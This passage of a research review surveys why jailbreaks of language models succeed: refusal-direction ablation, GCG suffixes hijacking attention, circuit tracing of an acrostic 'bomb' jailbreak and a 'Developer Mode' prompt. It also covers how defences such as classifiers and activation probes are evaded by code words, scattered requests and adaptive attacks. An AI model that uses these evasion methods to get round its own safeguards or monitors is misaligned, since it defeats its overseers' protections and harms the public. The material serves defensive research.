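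The theory may describe today's leading models less well. Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from small open models, and many newer models reason at length before they reply. Outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison on a closed model, because it requires the probabilities from before and after safety training. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls current safety training shallow, and proposes that a model assess each request and record a decision before it answers.

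### Which explanation fits which attack

The three theories from image classification apply most directly to altered pictures because, as Jain and colleagues note, a vision-language model's encoder inherits the weaknesses of image networks. These weaknesses are enough to explain why a model describes a tank as an ambulance. An image jailbreak also has to overcome the model's refusal, so it probably depends on gaps in safety training as well. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extends Wei and colleagues' two causes to models that take pictures. The gap that Xie and colleagues found between written replies and text drawn in a picture also looks like mismatched generalisation.

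Computed suffixes seem to need both kinds of explanation. Shallow training explains what the search aims for, and sensitivity to unnatural combinations of inputs might explain why a string of nonsense achieves it. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transfer best when they push a model's activations away from its refusal direction, along which its tendency to refuse varies. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted little about transfer. This suggests that a suffix acts more like noise in a picture than like an argument. But nobody has shown that superposition is responsible, since the tests of that theory used toy networks and image classifiers.

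Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation best explain attacks written as persuasive prose, especially role-play and poems. These attacks do not need tiny perturbations. Some attacks, such as false claims of permission and planted web pages, do not require a flaw of this kind.

These theories mostly describe different stages of the same process, so they can all be true. The data contain brittle patterns, the network packs them into too few dimensions, the small effects add up, and safety training then covers only part of the result. The theories conflict mainly over what developers should change. Ilyas and colleagues' theory suggests stopping models from learning brittle patterns. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same pattern could be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it, in which case the storage matters more.

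### A common cause for opacity and vulnerability

Opacity is not the cause in any of these theories, and the linear model shows that vulnerability doesn't require it. But superposition could produce both opacity and vulnerability. When a network has more features than neurons, a single neuron has to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. An attacker can also exploit the overlap between features. Opaque networks would then tend to be vulnerable, even though opacity doesn't cause the vulnerability.

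Some evidence supports such a link. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made a network's weights easier to interpret, and Gorton and Lewis cite later work that found the same for neurons. However, the 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of units had one main function, suggests that individual neurons may mix fewer functions than the theory implies. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a neuron with one main function can still respond weakly to other things, and features can also overlap in parts of a network that have no neurons. Llama 3 8B, for example, selects from more than 128,000 tokens using only 4,096 dimensions.

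If superposition is the common cause of opacity and these attacks, a tool that let developers read every feature would not stop the attacks, because the interference would remain. Reducing superposition would make a network both easier to understand and safer. But superposition lets a network of a given size represent more than it otherwise could, so Gorton and Lewis expect that a developer who removed it would have to accept a less capable model or build a larger one.

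## What happens inside a model when an attack succeeds?

Anyone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes during a jailbreak. Researchers have used such records to find signals that control refusal, and in small open models they can often switch refusal on or off by changing those signals. They have found it harder to explain why a particular attack works.

### Recording and changing activations

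A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, its activations at each layer form a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers and passes the result on. Only *attention heads* carry information from one token's list to another's. The model computes the first word of its reply from the list for the last token of the prompt, so information about a harmful request has to reach that list through attention.

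Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, so the last token before the model's reply usually belongs to the template rather than the user's message. Many studies concentrate on the positions of the template's final few tokens, which come between the message and the reply.

Researchers generally start by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. A difference may only reflect the topic, so they also change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. They can strengthen a signal, delete it, or *patch* it, which means replacing it with its value from another prompt. A good experiment also includes random changes of the same kind, since almost any large enough disturbance will alter a model's output.

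### One direction for refusal

The best-known finding comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

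They did this at every layer and every template position after the instruction, and kept the result that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. This is the model's *refusal direction*. To remove it from an activation $x$, they computed

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} x$ measures how far the activation extends in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In two dimensions, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the product is 2, so $x' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new activation has no component along $\hat{r}$, and everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged.

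When the researchers did this at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. When they added $r$ to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Editing the weights can also make the removal permanent, with the same effect. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time, about the same as GCG achieved by computing a new suffix for each request (79.5%). The edited version of the smallest Llama 2 model did so only 22.6% of the time with the developer's standard system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation), but 79.9% of the time without it, and anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out.

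The edit did little damage to normal use. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues think this is because these topics are close to those that models refuse to discuss. The edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, though people could already remove refusals from open models by retraining them.

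The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of changing it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### More than one direction

Later studies complicated this result. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of them from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The harmfulness signal appears at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal in the template tokens after it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place.

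Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds, such as declining a request too vague to answer, had nothing to do with safety. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

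Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to make a model safer this way. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

Removing a direction gave a less uniform result. Without the safety direction, the models hardly refused harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. Refusal therefore seems to have a large shared component, plus others that a single safety direction misses.

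### What a computed suffix does

Arditi and colleagues also studied how a computed suffix interferes with refusal. They took one suffix that worked on the smallest Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful instructions. At the last token, the activations' component along the refusal direction was then about as small as it was for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the computed suffix they drew mainly on the suffix.

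That result came from one suffix on one small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested the idea at a much larger scale, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the final template tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. The block often worked even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the model's reply, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening.

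They also ran the test in reverse. In 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, they copied what attention had added at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how strongly a suffix captures attention, the researchers split the total contribution of attention at the last token, $Y$, into parts from different stretches of the prompt. The suffix's share is

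$$D = \frac{Y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Across 350 suffixes, those with a larger share also tended to work on more requests (a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers). The relationship held even when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

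A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, but the finding suggested a defence. The researchers cut the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. They did this for every prompt, without knowing whether it contained an attack. The table shows the effect on a set of GCG prompts, about 60% of which originally worked, and on two tests of normal use.

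| Model | GCG success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

This protection is worth the small loss of quality. However, the researchers computed all the suffixes on the unprotected models, so the attacks were not adaptive. The defence may also do little against role-play or poems, because handwritten attacks already capture much less attention.

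### Tracing a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find a refusal direction, researchers have to know in advance that they are looking for refusal. *Attribution graphs* require less guesswork. To make one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, train a "replacement model" that replaces parts of the original with more interpretable components, then trace which features influenced which others in producing a particular output word. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an *error node*, which has an influence but no interpretation.

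In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They first traced how it refused a direct request for bomb-making instructions. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal.

Researchers traced a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a phrase and asked Claude to decode the word and explain how to make one. Claude wrote out the word and gave a sentence of partial information before refusing. According to the researchers' graph of its internal steps, the model had produced the letters through separate steps that it never combined into the concept of a bomb. Even after writing the word, it did not connect it with the request for instructions. Features for making a bomb became active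 only when the reply restated the request, and they reached about 80% of their strength when a user asks directly how to make one.

By then the model was in the middle of a sentence, and its tendency to finish the sentence was stronger than its tendency to refuse. It had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal there, and it refused at the start of the next sentence.

The researchers checked this account by artificially activating a feature for bomb-making as soon as the model had decoded the word, which could make it refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. So the model seems not to have linked the object to the request. The graph could not show why, because it traces only active features.

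In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from the same team, Chen and Lindsey (2025) examined a similar attack that had failed, in which the user spelled out the word with spaces between the letters. The researchers expected this prompt to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak. But its graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, so the model must have refused for some other reason.

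If so, Claude should also have refused when "make" was changed to "detect", and it did. Its reply to this harmless question wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. The team confirmed with ordinary prompts that the spaced-out spelling made the model more likely to refuse. Examining the model's internals had led them to this fault, which they hadn't been looking for.

Chen and Lindsey still couldn't explain this. When they traced the features for harmful requests back to their causes, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculated that the spelling resembles jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence. They also found that some labeled features looked narrower than they were because the public examples illustrating them weren't varied enough.

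### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation fits every attack. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that works, then searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that would restore the refusal.

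The changes follow directions from a sparse autoencoder, so that each one ideally has a meaning. Suppose $h$ is an activation in the jailbreak, $h_o$ is the matching activation in the original request, and $v$ is a feature's direction with length 1. LOCA replaces the activation with

$$h' = h - v\,(v^{\mathsf T} h) + v\,(v^{\mathsf T} h_o)$$

The first two terms are the formula for removing a direction. The third puts back the amount of the feature found in the original request. There are too many combinations of token and feature to test each one, so LOCA uses the gradient to estimate how much changing each would narrow the gap between the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to the two prompts. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates and repeats up to 20 times.

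The jailbreaks came from a collection of 10,800 attacks made by 35 methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the refusal with six to eight changes on average in the early layers. It needed about 9 on Gemma 3 27B, 10 on Qwen3 8B and 12 on Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes, though Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to a task they weren't designed for. A separate test supports LOCA's design, because LOCA did worse when the researchers stopped recalculating after each change or averaged the gradient over all the tokens.

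In one example, a prompt put Llama into a fictional "Developer Mode" and got it to explain how to acquire illegal firearms. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests, and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code. The code feature's involvement suggests that the prompt had made the request look like harmless programming.

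This is a plausible explanation, but the same attack was harder to interpret at an earlier layer. LOCA needed five changes there, and the last strengthened a feature associated with *harmless* questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they probably misread what that feature represents. They also found that LOCA worked just as well when they matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, which they didn't expect and can't fully explain.

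Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored if the first word of the reply matched the first word of the original refusal. This measure can be wrong, because a reply may open like a refusal and then comply. In about 10% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama, the harmful reply began with the same word as the original refusal. In a smaller check on 50 Llama jailbreaks, a classifier judged the complete replies, and LOCA still did better than the other two methods. They did not measure the effect on normal use. LOCA also needs the plain version of the request, which a company facing a new attack may not have, so for now it is a tool for diagnosis.

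### Signals of harm that survive

In some successful attacks, the model still represents the request as harmful. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B responsible for this. For each model, they used pairs of prompts in which the model refused a request when asked directly but answered it under attack. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

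Attacks had opposite effects on two groups of attention heads, as measured by how much each head contributed to the refusal direction. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but only weakly under attack. Another 19 in Llama 2 and 17 in Llama 3, mostly in middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. The words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally. The difference came from the text the attacker added around the request, which suppressed the first group and excited the second.

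To test whether the first group matters, the researchers suppressed those heads while the model processed plain harmful requests. With eight heads suppressed, Llama 3 complied 95.0% of the time and Llama 2 81.6%, compared with about 0% before. Suppressing the whole group raised the rates to 99.5% and 83.7%, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads produced rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Yin and colleagues note that suppressing these heads is enough to defeat refusal, but that real attacks may work in other ways. The replies stayed coherent, but the researchers ran no standard tests of the models' other abilities.

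The evidence for a surviving signal is less clear. During attacks, average activity along the refusal direction in the middle and later layers was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. But the measure ignores sign, so it counts activity against refusal as well as activity that favours it. Suppressing the second group of heads lowered the activity by only a further 18% and 14%, so other parts of the model must account for most of it. Still, enough information survives that Yin and colleagues could use it to build a detector of harmful requests.

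### Graphs and circuits

Two other studies looked at the connections between a model's components, both in Llama 2 7B. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) drew graphs of these connections for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless request and one attempted jailbreak. They measured the strength of each path by multiplying the strengths of its links, then calculated how much the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph changed under attack.

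This "path rerouting" was greater when attacks succeeded (correlation 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The numbers of suppressed and newly active features did not significantly predict success. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks redirect the computation rather than simply switching off safety features.

Only four of the 30 attacks worked, so the data can't support much of a conclusion. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a jailbreak well, because the harmless prompt asked about something like cooking while the attack asked about explosives, and the graphs would have differed even without a jailbreak. LOCA avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same request. When Wagle and colleagues deleted the three most prominent new features in each successful attack, the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases, although they write in the abstract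 that targeted interventions improve robustness.

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) had more success with a much larger deletion in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*. They looked for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Here the behaviour was agreeing to a harmful request that carried a computed suffix. They used 100 such prompts to find the circuit and 50 to test it. By their count, the model has about 1.6 million connections, and the circuit contained 5% of them.

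The researchers removed the circuit only while the model produced the first token of its reply, then let the intact model continue. On a general set of jailbreaks, the model refused 80% of the time, compared with 30% when they instead started the reply with a random token. On jailbreaks about hacking and theft, it refused 48% of the time, compared with 28% with a random token. Disrupting the first token therefore accounts for part of the effect, as one would expect if safety training mainly governs how a reply begins.

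The deletion was also crude. When the researchers removed the circuit for the whole reply, the model wrote nonsense, and even for the first token its output was nearly always the same. Mehrbod and colleagues did not test how removing the circuit affects ordinary requests. A circuit of roughly 80,000 connections may help locate a behaviour, but it is too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

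### One mechanism or many?

These studies disagree about whether jailbreaks have a common mechanism. Arditi and colleagues argue that suffixes work by suppressing one direction, and the study of attention capture explains how they might do it. Kumar and Ahuja argue that different attacks can strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that an attack may work differently for violence than for hacking. In the two cases from Claude, the model refused the direct request and the spaced-out one for different reasons.

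Both views could be right about different stages of the computation. Many features may influence whether a model refuses, and their effects may then combine into a much simpler signal shortly before it replies. LOCA's results fit this explanation. In the early layers of Llama, its changes fell mostly on tokens in the user's message, but by the middle layers they had shifted towards the template tokens, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. The same explanation would also account for why Joad and colleagues found 11 different directions that all controlled refusal in much the same way.

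If this is correct, a defender could monitor or reinforce the final signal without understanding every attack, but the model might then refuse harmless requests too. Repairing the earlier stages might be more precise but could require a separate fix for each kind of attack. A useful test would be to run LOCA on thousands of jailbreaks and count how often the same few features appear.

The studies also differ on whether the model detects the harm. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study in which models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. In the Claude example, the model did not make the connection until it had started to answer. This difference may depend on the attack, since hiding a word can keep a model from recognising a request, while adding a suffix to a plain request leaves the harmful words visible.

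Experiments that restore refusal can't show on their own what an attack changed inside a model. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even to discuss yoga, so a change that makes it refuse a jailbreak doesn't necessarily undo what the attacker did. LOCA reduces this problem by using only values from the original request, but the change it finds could still produce the same refusal through a different mechanism.

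### Small models, text prompts and known attacks

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, several of them released in 2023 or 2024. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but they warn that their results may not apply to larger or proprietary models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only closed commercial model described here, and its own developer did the tracing, which outsiders could not have done without the weights.

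The explanations also came after the attacks. Researchers needed jailbreaks that already worked to apply LOCA and to find the two groups of attention heads and the jailbreak circuit. The fault in how Claude handled spaced-out letters is the closest to an exception, but researchers found it while studying a known attack. Explaining a known jailbreak is easier than predicting the next one, though it may help a developer fix the weakness it exploits.

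All of these experiments used text. Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to vision-language models, and Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2026 defence that steers such a model's activations to block jailbreaks. The text results may not carry over directly, because a picture does not reach the language model as ordinary tokens and could affect refusal in ways that no typed prompt can.

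## Does seeing inside a model help to detect and repair flaws?

Access to a model's activations, the numbers it already computes to produce its output, has made detecting misuse much cheaper. Google uses small detectors in Gemini that check these activations for signs of misuse, and Anthropic has tested similar ones on real traffic to Claude. On known attacks, these detectors do about as well as separate language models that cost thousands of times as much to run. The evidence that they stop determined attackers is much weaker.

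### Defences that ignore the internals

An input filter checks a prompt before the model answers it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes on five open models. A stricter version, which checked each stretch of ten tokens separately, caught all of them but also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions.

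The researchers then made the search prefer natural-looking suffixes. Nearly all of these got past the simple filter, but only about 20% got past the strict one. Giving naturalness any more weight made the suffixes useless. Suffix searches have improved a great deal since 2023, so the strict filter might do worse today.

A second model can also paraphrase each prompt, which keeps the meaning but breaks up a computed suffix. Paraphrasing can worsen the answers to harmless requests, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest using it only on prompts that a filter has flagged.

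Adversarial training changes the model itself. In each round, the program searches for the most damaging perturbation, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training requires a new attack at every step. An attack on an image model needs only one to five gradient computations, but the GCG attack in this study took 513,000 model evaluations. Developers of language models can train on old attacks instead, which takes much less computation but may not prepare the model for new ones.

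### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded a model with two safety classifiers that do not use its activations. One reads the user's request. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate gets too high.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and replies for each kind. The developers then translate and reword the examples, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger emerges, they can edit the list and generate more examples.

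Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports did so, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it far too strict to use as a product.

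A revised version of the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The red-teamers spent their 3,000 hours testing a different system from the one with this small increase in refusals. Anthropic also reports that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

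The classifiers stopped many more attacks than ordinary safety training did. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably so low because attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

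### Why false alarms matter

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary requests, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 attacks. A detector that catches 95 of the attacks and flags 0.1% of the harmless requests raises 10,000 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.94\%$$

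Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flagged requests that are attacks to only 0.99%. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% of harmless requests would raise it to 8.7%. At the strict perplexity filter's false-alarm rate of about 9%, the service would wrongly flag around 900,000 requests.

A company might accept a share of 0.94% if an alarm only blocks a single reply, but it could not reasonably ban users or report them to the police on that basis. Pooling alarms from the same account would help, since someone who sets off the detector repeatedly is more likely to be an attacker. However, a chemist could also do so in the course of normal work. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for general traffic, so an average refusal rate understates the burden on people whose work resembles what the detector is designed to catch.

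### Detectors that read activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing found in the first classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in code words, which could look harmless because the output classifier examined only the reply. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another.

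The researchers responded by having a single classifier read the reply together with the request. This "exchange classifier" cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To save money, they had a smaller classifier check everything first and pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing but does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

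In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*. The probe multiplies each of the protected model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. At token $t$, with activations $a_t$, it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The probe uses activations from every layer, and its score is averaged over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores.

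The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers may have to train a new one for each model, whereas they can reuse a separate classifier.

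Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the 8% of cases where a probe's output was least certain reduced errors further, although the error estimates were imprecise. They also report that combining a probe with Flash can do better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

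These probes often failed on inputs unlike their training examples, especially long ones. A simple probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt, which can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 4 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.975, so the prompt looks harmless. One of the new designs uses the highest score instead, which here is 4. Kramár and colleagues found that this helped with long prompts, but jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained a problem.

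### Harder to break, or only cheaper?

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of their system. They counted a flaw as serious if it let attackers get answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
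| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system needs about an eighth as much compute to run as the version with two classifiers, but it refused slightly more traffic. The probe on its own also wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

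The table gives little reason to think that the probe made the system harder to break. At the flaw rate of the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 flaws on average. The chance of finding one or none would be about 48%, so the better result could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Bounty hunters had not found one for the two-classifier version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

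Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence that activations contain useful information that a separate classifier misses. They tested their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe nearly matched the larger classifier, and the two together missed fewer attacks than either alone. This combination also outperformed a pair of separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which somewhat favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

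The attackers who produced those exchanges were not trying to get past this probe. Anthropic says internal probes are "harder to fool" than the model's final output, but gives no measurement to support this. Attackers can also evade detectors that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

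Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested how well twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection cope with attackers who adapt. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work, such as an automated search or an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning.

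| Defence | What it does | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's instructions | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by computer | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
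| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% success |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% success |
| MELON | Checks whether the model takes the same actions without the user's request | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

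The rates show how misleading the original tests were, in which fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, for example. They can't be used to pick the best defence, because they come from different tests. People did even better than the automated methods. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset where the researchers compared people with the automated search, the participants together succeeded in all cases and the search in 69%.

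Circuit Breakers is the only one of the twelve defences built around the model's internal states. Its developers train the model so that its activations on harmful content no longer resemble those that normally produce a harmful answer, while activations on harmless content stay much the same. This is meant to stop the harmful computation however the attacker words the request. The adaptive attack still succeeded every time on a standard set of harmful requests, so working on internal states did not by itself make the defence robust.

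Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power. When they tested separate detectors, their automated search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer might never see. A company can also limit attempts and suspend accounts, so a success rate of over 90% in these tests does not mean that 90% of real attacks would succeed. The researchers call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because detectors stop less sophisticated attackers. The researchers did not test the Constitutional Classifiers, and none of the twelve defences they did test had been through thousands of hours of paid attacks.

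### When confusion looks like robustness

Defences for image classifiers had also looked promising and later failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on what the researchers called *obfuscated gradients*. The gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so the usual attacks could not follow it, although the networks were still vulnerable.

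Some of these defences passed each picture through a filter $g$ that removed noise before the classifier $f$ saw it. If the filter has no usable gradient, an attack on the whole system stalls. But a filter of this kind changes the picture only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$, and an attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

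The estimate is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they included an approximation of JPEG compression in their search for adversarial illusions. Against defences that add randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions.

Attacks designed to get around hidden gradients completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on hiding them, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially defeated the seventh. Adversarial training held up better because it does not depend on hiding the gradient. One adversarially trained network still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under an attack that could change each colour value by up to about 8/255 of its full range.

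Obfuscated gradients leave some warning signs. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed. If either fails, the attack probably needs improving. But passing these checks does not prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the usual list of signs misses some cases, particularly in defences that add noise inside the network.

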